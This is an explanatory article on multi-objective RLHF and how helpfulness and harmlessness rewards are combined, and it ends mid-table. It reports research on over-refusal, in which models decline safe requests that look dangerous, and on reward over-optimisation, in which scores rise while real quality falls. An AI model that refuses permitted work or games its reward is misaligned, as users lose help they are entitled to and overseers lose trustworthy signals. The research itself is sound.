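# Multi-objective RLHF and critique-based reward models: balancing helpfulness and harmlessness in language models

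## What is single-preference RLHF, and what would it mean to balance two goals?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of which responses are better. It suits goals that people recognise easily but cannot write down as a rule, such as giving useful answers or using the right tone. Researchers first applied RLHF to control problems and Atari games, and later to summarising text and following instructions. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

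RLHF is now one part of post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on web text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into three kinds. Instruction fine-tuning teaches the model to answer questions by imitating example answers. Preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF, adjusts qualities that people have to judge. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards covers tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. No program can check helpfulness or harmlessness in general, so developers still depend on judgments for both.

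Single-preference RLHF is the ordinary form of RLHF. It trains one reward model, which scores responses, on one overall preference label per pair of responses.

### From a human choice to a score

The process starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers give it a prompt, sample several responses, and ask a person which are better. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, which set the standard recipe, labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine responses give 36 comparisons. Each comparison includes the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not the labeller's reason for the choice.

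The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and response into a single number. To get from choices to numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is e raised to its score r, the rule becomes:

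P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that about 82 labellers in 100 would choose A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the labeller's choice. If the labeller chose A, the loss is 0.20 and training widens the gap a little. If the labeller chose B, the loss is 1.70 and training narrows the gap, with a push about four and a half times as strong.

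The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction as any other pair 1.5 apart, so the scale has no natural zero and no score by itself marks a response as acceptable.

The formula also can't represent disagreement about what matters. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, and the other gives a full, well-organised answer. The full answer is more helpful but less harmless, so a labeller who may give only one overall label has to decide privately which quality counts for more. If the labellers split evenly, the best-fitting gap is zero, the same as for two responses that nobody can tell apart.

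### Training the policy on the score

The language model in training is the policy. Developers adjust it to maximise the following quantity, averaged over prompts and over the policy's own responses:

reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

The reference is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference. It is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for the response and the reference's. If the policy gives a response a probability of 0.02 and the reference gives it 0.001, the logarithm of the ratio is about 3. With β at 0.1, that response loses 0.3 points of reward.

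This KL penalty is used because the reward model only approximates what people want. Training too hard on it leads to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic showed this by splitting their preference data in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies on one reward model and checked them with the other. The two agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still had a KL penalty in 2026, although many developers switch it off when training on verifiable rewards.

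The objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one, so a smaller β gives the scores more influence. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and have the scores 2.0 and 0.5 from above, the better one becomes about 4.5 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 20 times as likely when β is 0.5.

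Nobody can compute that solution directly, because it requires a sum over every possible response. Three methods approach it in practice.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adds a value model, which predicts at each token (a word or piece of a word) how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the reward obtained minus this prediction. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. It stops adjusting a token's probability once that probability has moved in the intended direction by more than a set fraction, for example 20%, since the responses were sampled. PPO needs a lot of memory because the policy, reference model, reward model and value model must all be loaded at once.

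Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, does not use the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3 become advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Scores of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 give the same advantages, so a trivial difference can affect training as much as a large one. GRPO also keeps the KL penalty as a separate term, whereas RLHF with PPO normally subtracts it from the reward before computing advantages.

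Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh responses during training. It works straight from a fixed set of preference pairs. Write π for the policy's probability of a response and π₀ for the reference's, and let A be the chosen response and B the rejected one:

loss = −log sigmoid( β × [ log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B)) ] )

The loss falls when training raises the probability of the chosen response, relative to the starting model, more than that of the rejected response. This is the same Bradley-Terry loss, with β times the log-ratio in place of the score. Because only the difference matters, the loss can also fall when both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops further. Lambert reports that this happens in practice. He also says DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but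 developers use it widely because it is simple and takes little compute.

In their basic form, PPO and GRPO take one number per response, and DPO takes one label per pair of responses. A developer with two goals therefore has to combine them by asking labellers to weigh both, by mixing training data for each goal, or by using an explicit formula such as a weighted sum of scores.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and over-refusal

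Helpfulness is how well a response does what the user asked for or needs. Harmlessness is the absence of content that would hurt someone, such as assistance with a crime or abusive language. Researchers have made these loose definitions precise in different ways. Bai and colleagues mostly left both definitions to their crowdworkers. In one task, workers asked for help with ordinary text-based work and picked the more helpful and honest response. In another, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. Dai and colleagues gave their workers a list of 14 categories of harm and counted a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Harmlessness scores from the two projects are therefore not directly comparable.

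Even when a request is harmless, an answer can meet one goal without meeting the other. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a 2026 paper on over-refusal, uses the prompt "How to kill a python process", in which "process" means a running program. An assistant could refuse, apologising and declining to help with killing anything. It could give a partial answer, explaining how to list the running programs and find the right one but leaving out the command that stops it. Or it could give a full answer, with both steps and a suggestion to try the ordinary stop command before the forced one.

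All three are harmless, but they differ greatly in helpfulness. The refusal is an example of over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the model could have answered safely. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* attributes over-refusal to harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. Making a model more likely to reject the harmful prompts can make it reject the harmless ones too. Lambert records that Anthropic's released model Claude 2.1 declined a nearly identical request in 2023, though he blames the developers' data guidelines and deployment settings as well as the training. He notes that such refusals have since become less prominent.

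Researchers measure over-refusal with collections of safe prompts that look dangerous. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes two common ones: XSTest, with 250 hand-written prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 prompts in ten categories.

A model's measured refusal rate depends on how partial refusals are counted. *UpSafe°C* (2025), which presents a method for making a model's safety adjustable, reports full and partial refusals separately on a hard subset of OR-Bench. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model refused 39.9% of these harmless prompts outright and 1.0% partially. With the new method, it refused 30.1% outright and 9.7% partially. Outright refusals fell by almost ten percentage points, but the combined rate barely changed, from 40.9% to 39.8%. The partial refusals had a median length of 2,227 characters, against 48 for outright ones, so some may have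 met the user's need, but length alone cannot show whether they did.

### What a better balance would be

One answer dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of answers that no other available answer dominates. Among answers on the front, doing better on one goal means doing worse on another. The table gives invented scores out of ten for the three answers about the Python process.

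| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness, scored correctly | Harmlessness, from a scorer that reacts to the word "kill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Partial answer | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Full answer | 9 | 10 | 6 |

With correct scores, the full answer dominates the other two, so it is the only one on the front and there is no trade-off to make. With the oversensitive scorer, no answer dominates any other, so all three are on the front and the refusal looks like a legitimate choice for a cautious developer. The scoring error alone creates the conflict in the last column. For a request that is really dangerous, a correct scorer would also rank the full answer lowest on harmlessness, and the conflict would be real.

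The same idea applies to whole models, with each model as a point whose coordinates are its average helpfulness and average harmlessness over many prompts. If a new training method produces a model that refuses less often but gives more harmful answers, that model may just be at a different point on the old front, which a developer could have reached by changing a setting in the old method. A model that is more helpful at the same level of harm, or less harmful at the same level of helpfulness, is a stronger result. A single pair of averages is often not enough to distinguish the two cases.

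### More scores, or a different way to produce a score

Two separate changes to single-preference RLHF might bring such an improvement. In multi-objective RLHF, each goal has its own reward, and developers combine the rewards during or after training. A critique-based reward model first writes an assessment of the response, then bases its score or verdict on that text.

Multi-objective RLHF and critique-based reward models can each be used without the other. Dai and colleagues, for example, used multiple objectives without critiques. They asked labellers to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model, which gives more harmful responses higher scores, on the harmlessness rankings. Both are scalar reward models, which output only a number.

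It is also common to combine written critiques with a single preference. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, distinguishes scalar reward models from generative ones, which write critiques in ordinary language, and semi-scalar ones, which produce both a critique and a number. Each type can be used with one goal or several. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt for a language model judge, which should compare two responses on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then name one winner or declare a tie. Although the judge considers six qualities, a policy trained on its verdicts would still receive a single preference per pair.

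A developer can also make both changes together, by having a reward model write one assessment of how useful a response is and another of how much harm it could do, with a score for each. If this system beats single-preference RLHF, the gain could come from the separate scores, the written assessments, or both. To find out which, the developer would need to do more training runs, each with only one of the changes.

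## Why do helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in training?

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on dangerous requests however the model is trained. But training a model to be harmless often also makes it less helpful on ordinary questions that have a safe and useful answer. Researchers have traced this wider conflict to the labels people give, the inner workings of the reward model, and the prompts in the training data.

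### One reward model for two sets of labels

Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from crowdworkers in separate tasks. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, and they pooled the two sets to train a single reward model. They also trained reward models on each set alone. Each of these did much worse than chance on the other goal, so a model trained only on helpfulness tended to favour the more harmful response.

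The pooled reward model did reasonably well on both goals, but early policies trained on it did not. Many gave the same exaggerated reply to any sensitive message, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed their data collection. In the harmlessness task, workers picked the more harmful reply, and the conversation continued from it. The data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid, but few of skilful replies to dangerous requests. Replying "I can't answer that" avoids all the harmful replies and is easy to learn. The policy soon reached the top of the range for harmlessness while its helpfulness still had room to improve. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this. The team advised others to have workers choose the better reply instead.

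Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) later audited the same data in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, reading about 4,200 of the replies that workers had preferred as more harmless. Only 11.8% were proper refusals or useful explanations of why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by writing nonsense or misunderstanding the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

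The auditors then used DPO to train three older models that had no previous safety training. After training on the helpfulness data alone, GPT-2 Large refused about 0.1% of the prompts in XSTest, whether safe or unsafe. After training on all the data, it refused 61.2% of the unsafe prompts, but also 33.7% of the safe ones. It refused 92% of safe prompts about African Americans, compared with 20% of those about older people. When the auditors removed training prompts that contained such identity terms, refusals fell to 23.2% for safe XSTest prompts and 49.2% for unsafe ones. They detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so these figures include some replies in which the model was merely confused. Even so, better training examples could have prevented a good part of the over-refusal.

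### What a single score does with two criteria

Pooled comparisons also leave out the question each worker was answering, a problem that better examples would not solve. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input.

*Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF* proves that when preference data contains hidden context, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. In an election, the rule gives a candidate one point for every rival placed lower on each ballot. For a response, the Borda count is the average probability that a labeler prefers it to one of the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited labels, comparisons spread evenly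 over all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score.

The result follows from minimizing the loss. At the minimum, the reward model's predicted chance that a response wins, averaged over its rivals, equals the response's actual share of wins. A higher score raises the predicted chance of beating every rival, so a response that wins more often overall must have a higher score, regardless of how strongly each labeller felt.

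The following invented example shows how this can go wrong. A user asks how to break into a stranger's email account, and there are four possible responses, each scored out of ten for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Half of the labels come from people judging helpfulness and half from people judging harmlessness, and each person picks the response that scores higher on their criterion.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Borda count | Score from the reward model |
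|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full working method | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Vague hints, with encouragement to try | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Vaguer hints, encouragement and an insult | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | −0.53 |

The vague hints win half of their comparisons with the full method, half with the refusal, and all with the insulting reply, for an average win rate of 0.67. This is the highest score, so RLHF would train the policy towards the hints. Yet helpfulness alone would favour the full method, and harmlessness alone would favour the refusal. No weighted average of the two goals would choose the hints either, because they average 2 under any weighting, while the better of the full method and the refusal averages at least 5.

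Nobody would choose the insulting reply, but including it breaks what would otherwise be a tie between the other three responses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states more generally that a pooled score depends on which pairs the developers happened to sample, as well as on people's preferences. It adds that DPO has the same problem, because leaving out the separate reward model does not settle whose preferences count.

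The comparison with voting has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports the objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast number of possible responses and changes as developers collect more data. The criterion is also not completely hidden in Anthropic's data, since the two tasks produced different kinds of prompt, which often indicate which criterion applied. Bai and colleagues suspected that their reward models first sorted prompts into these two kinds, and that larger models did so better. When they gave the harmlessness loss ten times its usual weight, a model with 13 million parameters lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, but one with 52 billion lost only 1.5%.

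The Borda problem should therefore be worst for prompts that are hard to sort. Jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into a harmful answer, are a good test. Siththaranjan and colleagues gave reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, one safe and one harmful. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons, the model trained on both was right 68.2% of the time, and the helpfulness-only model 72.6%.

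They also trained a reward model on the pooled labels to output a range of plausible scores for each response instead of one number. The range was wide where the labels conflicted. When they compared responses by the middle of the range, the model preferred the harmful response for 32.1% of the jailbreaks. Using the bottom of the range reduced this to 13.4% and left helpfulness accuracy unchanged at 66.2%. The pooled labels therefore contained evidence that the two goals conflicted, which an ordinary single score discards. These experiments tested only reward models, so they do not show how a policy trained on them would behave.

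### Interference inside the reward model

A reward model could also struggle because it uses the same internal parts for both goals. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) studied this with 54 reward models trained on Anthropic's data. These came from six small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on helpfulness only, harmlessness only, and both, with three random seeds. The table gives the average percentage of pairs in which each kind of reward model preferred the right response, compared with 50% for guessing.

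| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval Easy) | 87.4 | 17.8 | 88.4 |
| Dangerous requests (Refusals Dangerous) | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| Unsafe prompts in XSTest, where refusal is right | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| Safe prompts in XSTest, where an answer is right | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that mixed reward models often do worse than specialised ones, by more than 50 percentage points on dangerous requests. But the specialised models score highly by favouring one kind of response almost regardless of the prompt. The harmlessness model scores a refusal higher for nearly every prompt in XSTest, including 94% of the safe ones. Averaged over the safe and unsafe halves, the specialised models score 51% and 52%, little better than guessing, while the mixed model scores 75%. Only the mixed model can distinguish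 safe prompts from unsafe ones, which is necessary to avoid over-refusal.

Held-out comparisons from the training data give a fairer measure of how much mixing hurts performance, because each specialist is tested only on its own kind of prompt. In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed model trailed the average of the two specialists by about 6 points at 135 million parameters, 4 at 360 million and 1 at 1.7 billion. The older GPT-2 models showed no such trend, with gaps from 3.5 to 6 points. The SmolLM2 results match Bai and colleagues' findings at larger sizes, and suggest that much of the interference comes from a lack of capacity.

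To find where the interference occurs, Tanwar and Atanasova looked at individual neurons, the units whose activations make up a network's internal calculations. For each specialist, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its own data. About 50% of the neurons selected for at least one specialist were selected for both, compared with 30% for random selections.

Disabling the shared neurons in the mixed model, by setting their activations to zero, cut accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Disabling neurons that only one specialist relied on lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. With a 50% overlap, the shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

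Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether the neurons that matter to both goals support both or put them in conflict. They copied these neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model and recorded whether accuracy moved in the same direction. A score of 1 means that the two specialists' activations always had the same effect, and −1 means that they always had opposite effects. The score was −0.5 on harmlessness tests, compared with about 0.4 for randomly chosen neurons. It was close to zero on helpfulness tests, so the evidence for a direct conflict is limited to the harmlessness tests.

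*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports a similar result for policies trained with DPO. Copying shared activations from a helpfulness-trained model into a safety-trained one made the safety-trained model's answers both more helpful and more harmful, in all three models tested. Copying in the other direction made the helpfulness-trained model's answers less helpful and less harmful. Neurons for other goals overlapped much less with those for safety. The smaller overlap fits an earlier finding by Bai and colleagues that a large reward model could also learn to judge summaries without losing accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness.

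### Prompts that leave no room for both goals

Even a perfect reward model can only rank the responses it is given. If a prompt asks only for help with a crime, every safe response will be unhelpful by the usual measures. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that such one-sided prompts cause the conflict.

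Most of the experiments start from a version of Meta's LLaMA-3 that had only been instruction fine-tuned. They measured harmlessness as the percentage of safe replies to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and helpfulness as the win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The helpfulness training data came from either HelpSteer2 or UltraFeedback, both public datasets.

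| DPO training | Helpfulness data | Harmlessness (%) | Helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 46.73 | 50.00 |
| Safety only | – | 90.38 | 35.90 |
| Helpfulness only | HelpSteer2 | 30.00 | 68.32 |
| Both, 16 responses per prompt | HelpSteer2 | 99.52 | 54.41 |
| Both, 64 responses per prompt | HelpSteer2 | 99.42 | 54.33 |
| Helpfulness only | UltraFeedback | 38.46 | 77.23 |
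| Both, with rewritten prompts | UltraFeedback | 96.54 | 79.13 |

Training for either goal damaged the other. Huang and colleagues first tried to fix this by sampling more responses. They generated 16, 32 or 64 for each prompt, paired the best safe one with the worst unsafe one, and trained on the pairs. Harmlessness rose above 99%, but helpfulness stayed at 53% to 54% however many responses they sampled. At every sample size, over 30% of responses to the harmful prompts received the lowest possible helpfulness score.

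They then rewrote the prompts, using a method they call MORA (Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation):

1. Find safety prompts on which the model's average helpfulness is low.
2. Pair each with an unrelated harmless request, and have a language model blend the two into four natural-sounding messages.
3. Sample eight responses to each message, and drop any message whose responses are all safe or all unsafe.
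4. Keep the message with the largest gap in reward between its best safe response and its worst unsafe one, and use those two responses as a DPO pair.

In one example from Huang and colleagues, a user asks how to get a legally parked car towed, then asks which thinking errors cognitive behavioural therapy tries to correct. A good response declines the first request and answers the second. Refusing the whole message is no longer the best safe option, so the training pairs can reward helpfulness and safety together. Huang and colleagues replaced their pure safety data with 5,856 messages of this kind, and the resulting model beat the safety-only and helpfulness-only models on both helpfulness and safety.

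The helpfulness judge was told to ignore whether a response was illegal or dangerous, so a correct refusal of a purely harmful request had to score badly, however many responses were sampled. Rewriting a training prompt to add a harmless request only changes the test. It gives the model something useful to do, but the harmful half still gets a refusal, so the conflict over that half remains.

The final results are stronger evidence, because AdvBench and AlpacaEval kept their usual prompts. AlpacaEval consists mainly of harmless requests, so declining dangerous ones does not explain why safety training cut the win rate there from 50% to 35.9%. Different data produced a model that was both safer and more helpful, so this part of the trade-off came from the data.

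Whether the prompts in particular were to blame is less certain. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, kept the prompts and changed the response pairs. They found that in 60% of HelpSteer2 pairs the preferred response was not better on both goals, and they proved that such pairs push the two goals' training updates in opposite directions. They started with the safety-only model from the table and trained it for helpfulness on UltraFeedback, with these results:

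| Further training for helpfulness | Harmlessness (%) | Helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.38 | 35.90 |
| Original pairs | 56.53 | 72.29 |
| Only the original pairs whose winner is better on both goals | 90.96 | 43.35 |
| New pairs from eight fresh responses per prompt, better on both goals | 84.42 | 71.13 |

With the same training order, MORA reached 99.26% and 73.23%. Better pairs on unchanged prompts gave about two thirds of MORA's harmlessness gain over the original pairs, with almost the same helpfulness, so one-sided prompts are at most part of the cause of the conflict.

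MORA's effect on over-refusal is also unknown, because Huang and colleagues tested their models on AdvBench, AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA, none of which focuses on safe prompts that look dangerous. Refusing to explain how to kill a Python process would not lower a model's AdvBench score and would lower its AlpacaEval score very little.

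## How are several reward scores combined into one?

The usual training methods need a single reward score, so a developer who scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately has to combine the results. Combining several scores into one is called scalarisation, and the formula affects which response the policy learns to give.

Suppose a user asks how burglars get past a common type of door lock. Two reward models score three possible responses from 0 to 1, one for help and one for safety:

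- A = (0.2, 1.0) recommends calling a locksmith.
- D = (0.5, 0.6) explains the lock's weakness in general terms and suggests a better lock.
- C = (1.0, 0.1) gives step-by-step instructions.

All three are on the Pareto front because none beats another on both goals. Many developers would probably choose D, but the most common rule would never select it.

### Sums, products and thresholds

That rule is the weighted sum. If w is the weight on help, then:

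combined score = w × help + (1 − w) × safety

D beats A only if w is above 0.571, and beats C only if w is below 0.5. No weight meets both conditions. As w rises past about 0.53, the winner changes directly from A to C.

A product makes it harder for a high score on one goal to make up for a low score on the other:

combined score = help × safety

This ranks D first, with a score of 0.30, compared with 0.20 for A and 0.10 for C. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) lists a version that uses the weights as exponents, multiplying help^w by safety^(1 − w). D then comes first for any w between about 0.36 and 0.72. OpenAI has trained models on a product of helpfulness and safety scores.

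Multiplying scores only makes sense if they have a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry scores do not. Adding 2 to every score in the example would not change any predicted preference, but the products would become 6.6 for A, 6.5 for D and 6.3 for C, so A would win. Developers therefore have to put the scores on a fixed scale before multiplying them.

A threshold rule counts help only once safety reaches a bar t:

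combined score = help if safety ≥ t, otherwise 0

D wins if the bar is above 0.1 and no higher than 0.6. With a higher bar, only A passes. The rule is easy to explain, but it is sensitive to small errors near the bar, where a slight drop in D's safety score cuts its reward from 0.5 to 0. It also gives every response below the bar the same score, so the policy gets no extra reward for becoming somewhat safer.

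| Rule | A | D | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | A |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.64 | C |
| Product | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | D |
| Threshold, t = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | D |
| Threshold, t = 0.7 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | A |

### Llama 2's switch between two reward models

Meta used a form of threshold to train the chat version of Llama 2, its 2023 open model. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because one model might struggle to do both. Annotators followed different guidelines for each goal. Meta still mixed some safety data into the helpfulness model's training data and some helpfulness data into the safety model's. Helpfulness data made up 10% of the safety model's mix and made that model more accurate when both responses in a pair were safe.

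On Meta's own test pairs, the safety model matched annotators' preferences on 64.5% of safety comparisons and 56.2% of helpfulness comparisons. The helpfulness model matched them on 62.8% of safety comparisons and 63.2% of helpfulness comparisons, so it was almost as accurate on safety as the safety model.

During PPO, Meta used only one of the two scores for each response:

combined score = safety, if the prompt carries a safety tag or safety is below 0.15; otherwise help

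The tag marked prompts that might lead to an unsafe response. If the question about locks has no tag, A scores 0.2, D scores 0.5 and C scores 0.1, so D wins. If it has a tag, A scores 1.0, D scores 0.6 and C scores 0.1, so A wins. Helpfulness doesn't affect the score on tagged prompts, so the rule could encourage over-refusal if a harmless question were tagged by mistake.

For untagged prompts, the safety threshold of 0.15 determines which score a response receives. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses fell below it. The rest would have received their helpfulness score, as if they were safe. Meta then converted the combined scores back to an unbounded scale and standardised them to keep training stable and the scores in proportion to the KL penalty.

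### The log-sigmoid transform

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a rule that works like a product but starts from ordinary Bradley-Terry scores. They count a response as good on some goal if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. For harmlessness, the reference can be a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a response with score r is good is sigmoid(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference's score. The new reward is the logarithm of that probability:

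u = log sigmoid(r − r_ref)

The logarithm follows from RLHF's exact solution, which multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(reward/β). If β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good, the multiplier equals that probability. A response that is twice as likely to be good then gets a multiplier twice as large.

With two goals, the developer adds the two transformed rewards:

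combined score = log sigmoid(r_help − r_help,ref) + log sigmoid(r_safety − r_safety,ref)

Adding the logarithms of two probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. If the judgments of helpfulness and safety are independent for a given prompt and response, this sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is judged both helpful and safe. If we treat the scores of A, D and C as these probabilities, the sums are −1.61, −1.20 and −2.30, so D ranks first, as it does when the scores are multiplied.

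The transform also gives diminishing returns on each goal. Most users would hardly notice the difference between a response that beats the reference 99% of the time and one that does so 99.9% of the time. Yet with raw scores and β at 1, training multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about 10, compared with only 1.01 for transformed scores. Far below the reference, the transformed reward rises almost as fast as the raw one, so training concentrates on improving responses that are still poor.

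This changes how the two goals trade off. If one response has a 90% chance of being good on each goal and another has chances of 45% and 99%, an equally weighted sum of their raw scores is the same for both. The transformed sum favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy. They compared it with weighted sums of the raw scores, for which they tried weights on helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the best. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both goals.

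The transformed sum won more often at every level of drift from the starting model. The advantage was largest after heavy training, when policies trained on raw scores were over-optimising. The transformed sum also did better without any training, when the researchers picked the best of up to 191 sampled responses. Over-optimisation was slight in that test, so the gain probably came from requiring responses to meet both goals.

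Trying nine weights makes this a stronger comparison than one with a single arbitrary sum. But the definition of a win matches what the transformed sum is designed to achieve, and the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data. The researchers did not measure over-refusal. They did find that replies telling users to consult a doctor, therapist or other professional were less common with the transform. Bai and colleagues had noticed similar behavior in their early policies.

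The reference responses take the place of weights. Lowering the reference for safety makes that goal easier to satisfy, so training shifts to helpfulness sooner. A developer who uses this rule therefore still has to choose a trade-off, by deciding what counts as good enough on each goal. In a test on helpfulness alone, neither subtracting the reference nor applying the log-sigmoid improved results without the other.

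### When a weighted sum is enough

It matters less that the weighted sum doesn't choose D if the developer cares only about average scores, because a policy can vary its responses. If it gives A 56% of the time and C 44% of the time, its average scores are about 0.55 for help and 0.60 for safety. That is more helpful than always giving D, and just as safe on average.

In general, if a policy can mix responses freely, any mixture of two achievable averages is also achievable, so the Pareto front of averages never curves inward. Every point on it therefore maximizes some weighted sum. D loses under every weight because a mixture of A and C has higher average scores.

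At the weight where A and C tie on the weighted sum, the KL penalty determines how often the policy gives each. If the starting model gave A, D and C equally often and β were 0.1, the trained policy would give D about 27% of the time and A and C about 36% each.

However, each user gets one response, not an average. Under the mixture of A and C, 44% of the people who ask about the lock would receive instructions for breaking in. If the harm from those answers is serious, many refusals elsewhere do not make up for it. Applying the product to each response reflects this, since a policy that gives A and C equally often averages 0.15, while D scores 0.30. The choice between the rules therefore depends on whether the developer wants good averages or wants each response to be acceptable on both goals.

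### Rewards on different scales

Weights work as intended only if the scores are on comparable scales. Suppose the helpfulness model scored from 0 to 10, so that A, D and C received 2, 5 and 10 for helpfulness. Adding the safety scores would give totals of 3.0, 5.6 and 10.1. C would win easily, even though the developer intended the goals to count equally.

GRPO does not correct this, because it divides the total by a single standard deviation, which leaves the proportions between the rewards unchanged. The reward that varies most can also determine most of that standard deviation. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the total's variance. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that GRPO can improve one goal at the expense of the others, and proposes adjusting each reward by its variance so that all contribute evenly.

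### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO also loses information when it normalises a total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two rewards, each 0 or 1, and two responses per prompt. Suppose the responses have totals of 0 and 1 on one prompt, and 0 and 2 on another. GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 on both prompts, so a response that meets both goals gets no more credit than one that meets only one.

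Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), normalises each reward before adding:

1. For each reward, subtract the group's average and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Add the results for each response, with weights if some goals matter more.
3. Rescale the sums over the whole training batch, so that advantages do not grow with the number of rewards.

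When the totals are 0 and 1, the responses differ on only one reward, so the sums are −0.71 and 0.71. When the totals are 0 and 2, they differ on both, so the sums are −1.41 and 1.41. The final rescaling covers many prompts at once, so it preserves the difference between the two cases.

The table shows what happens if A, D and C are the three responses in a group and the goals have equal weight.

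| | A | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Advantage under GRPO | 1.15 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
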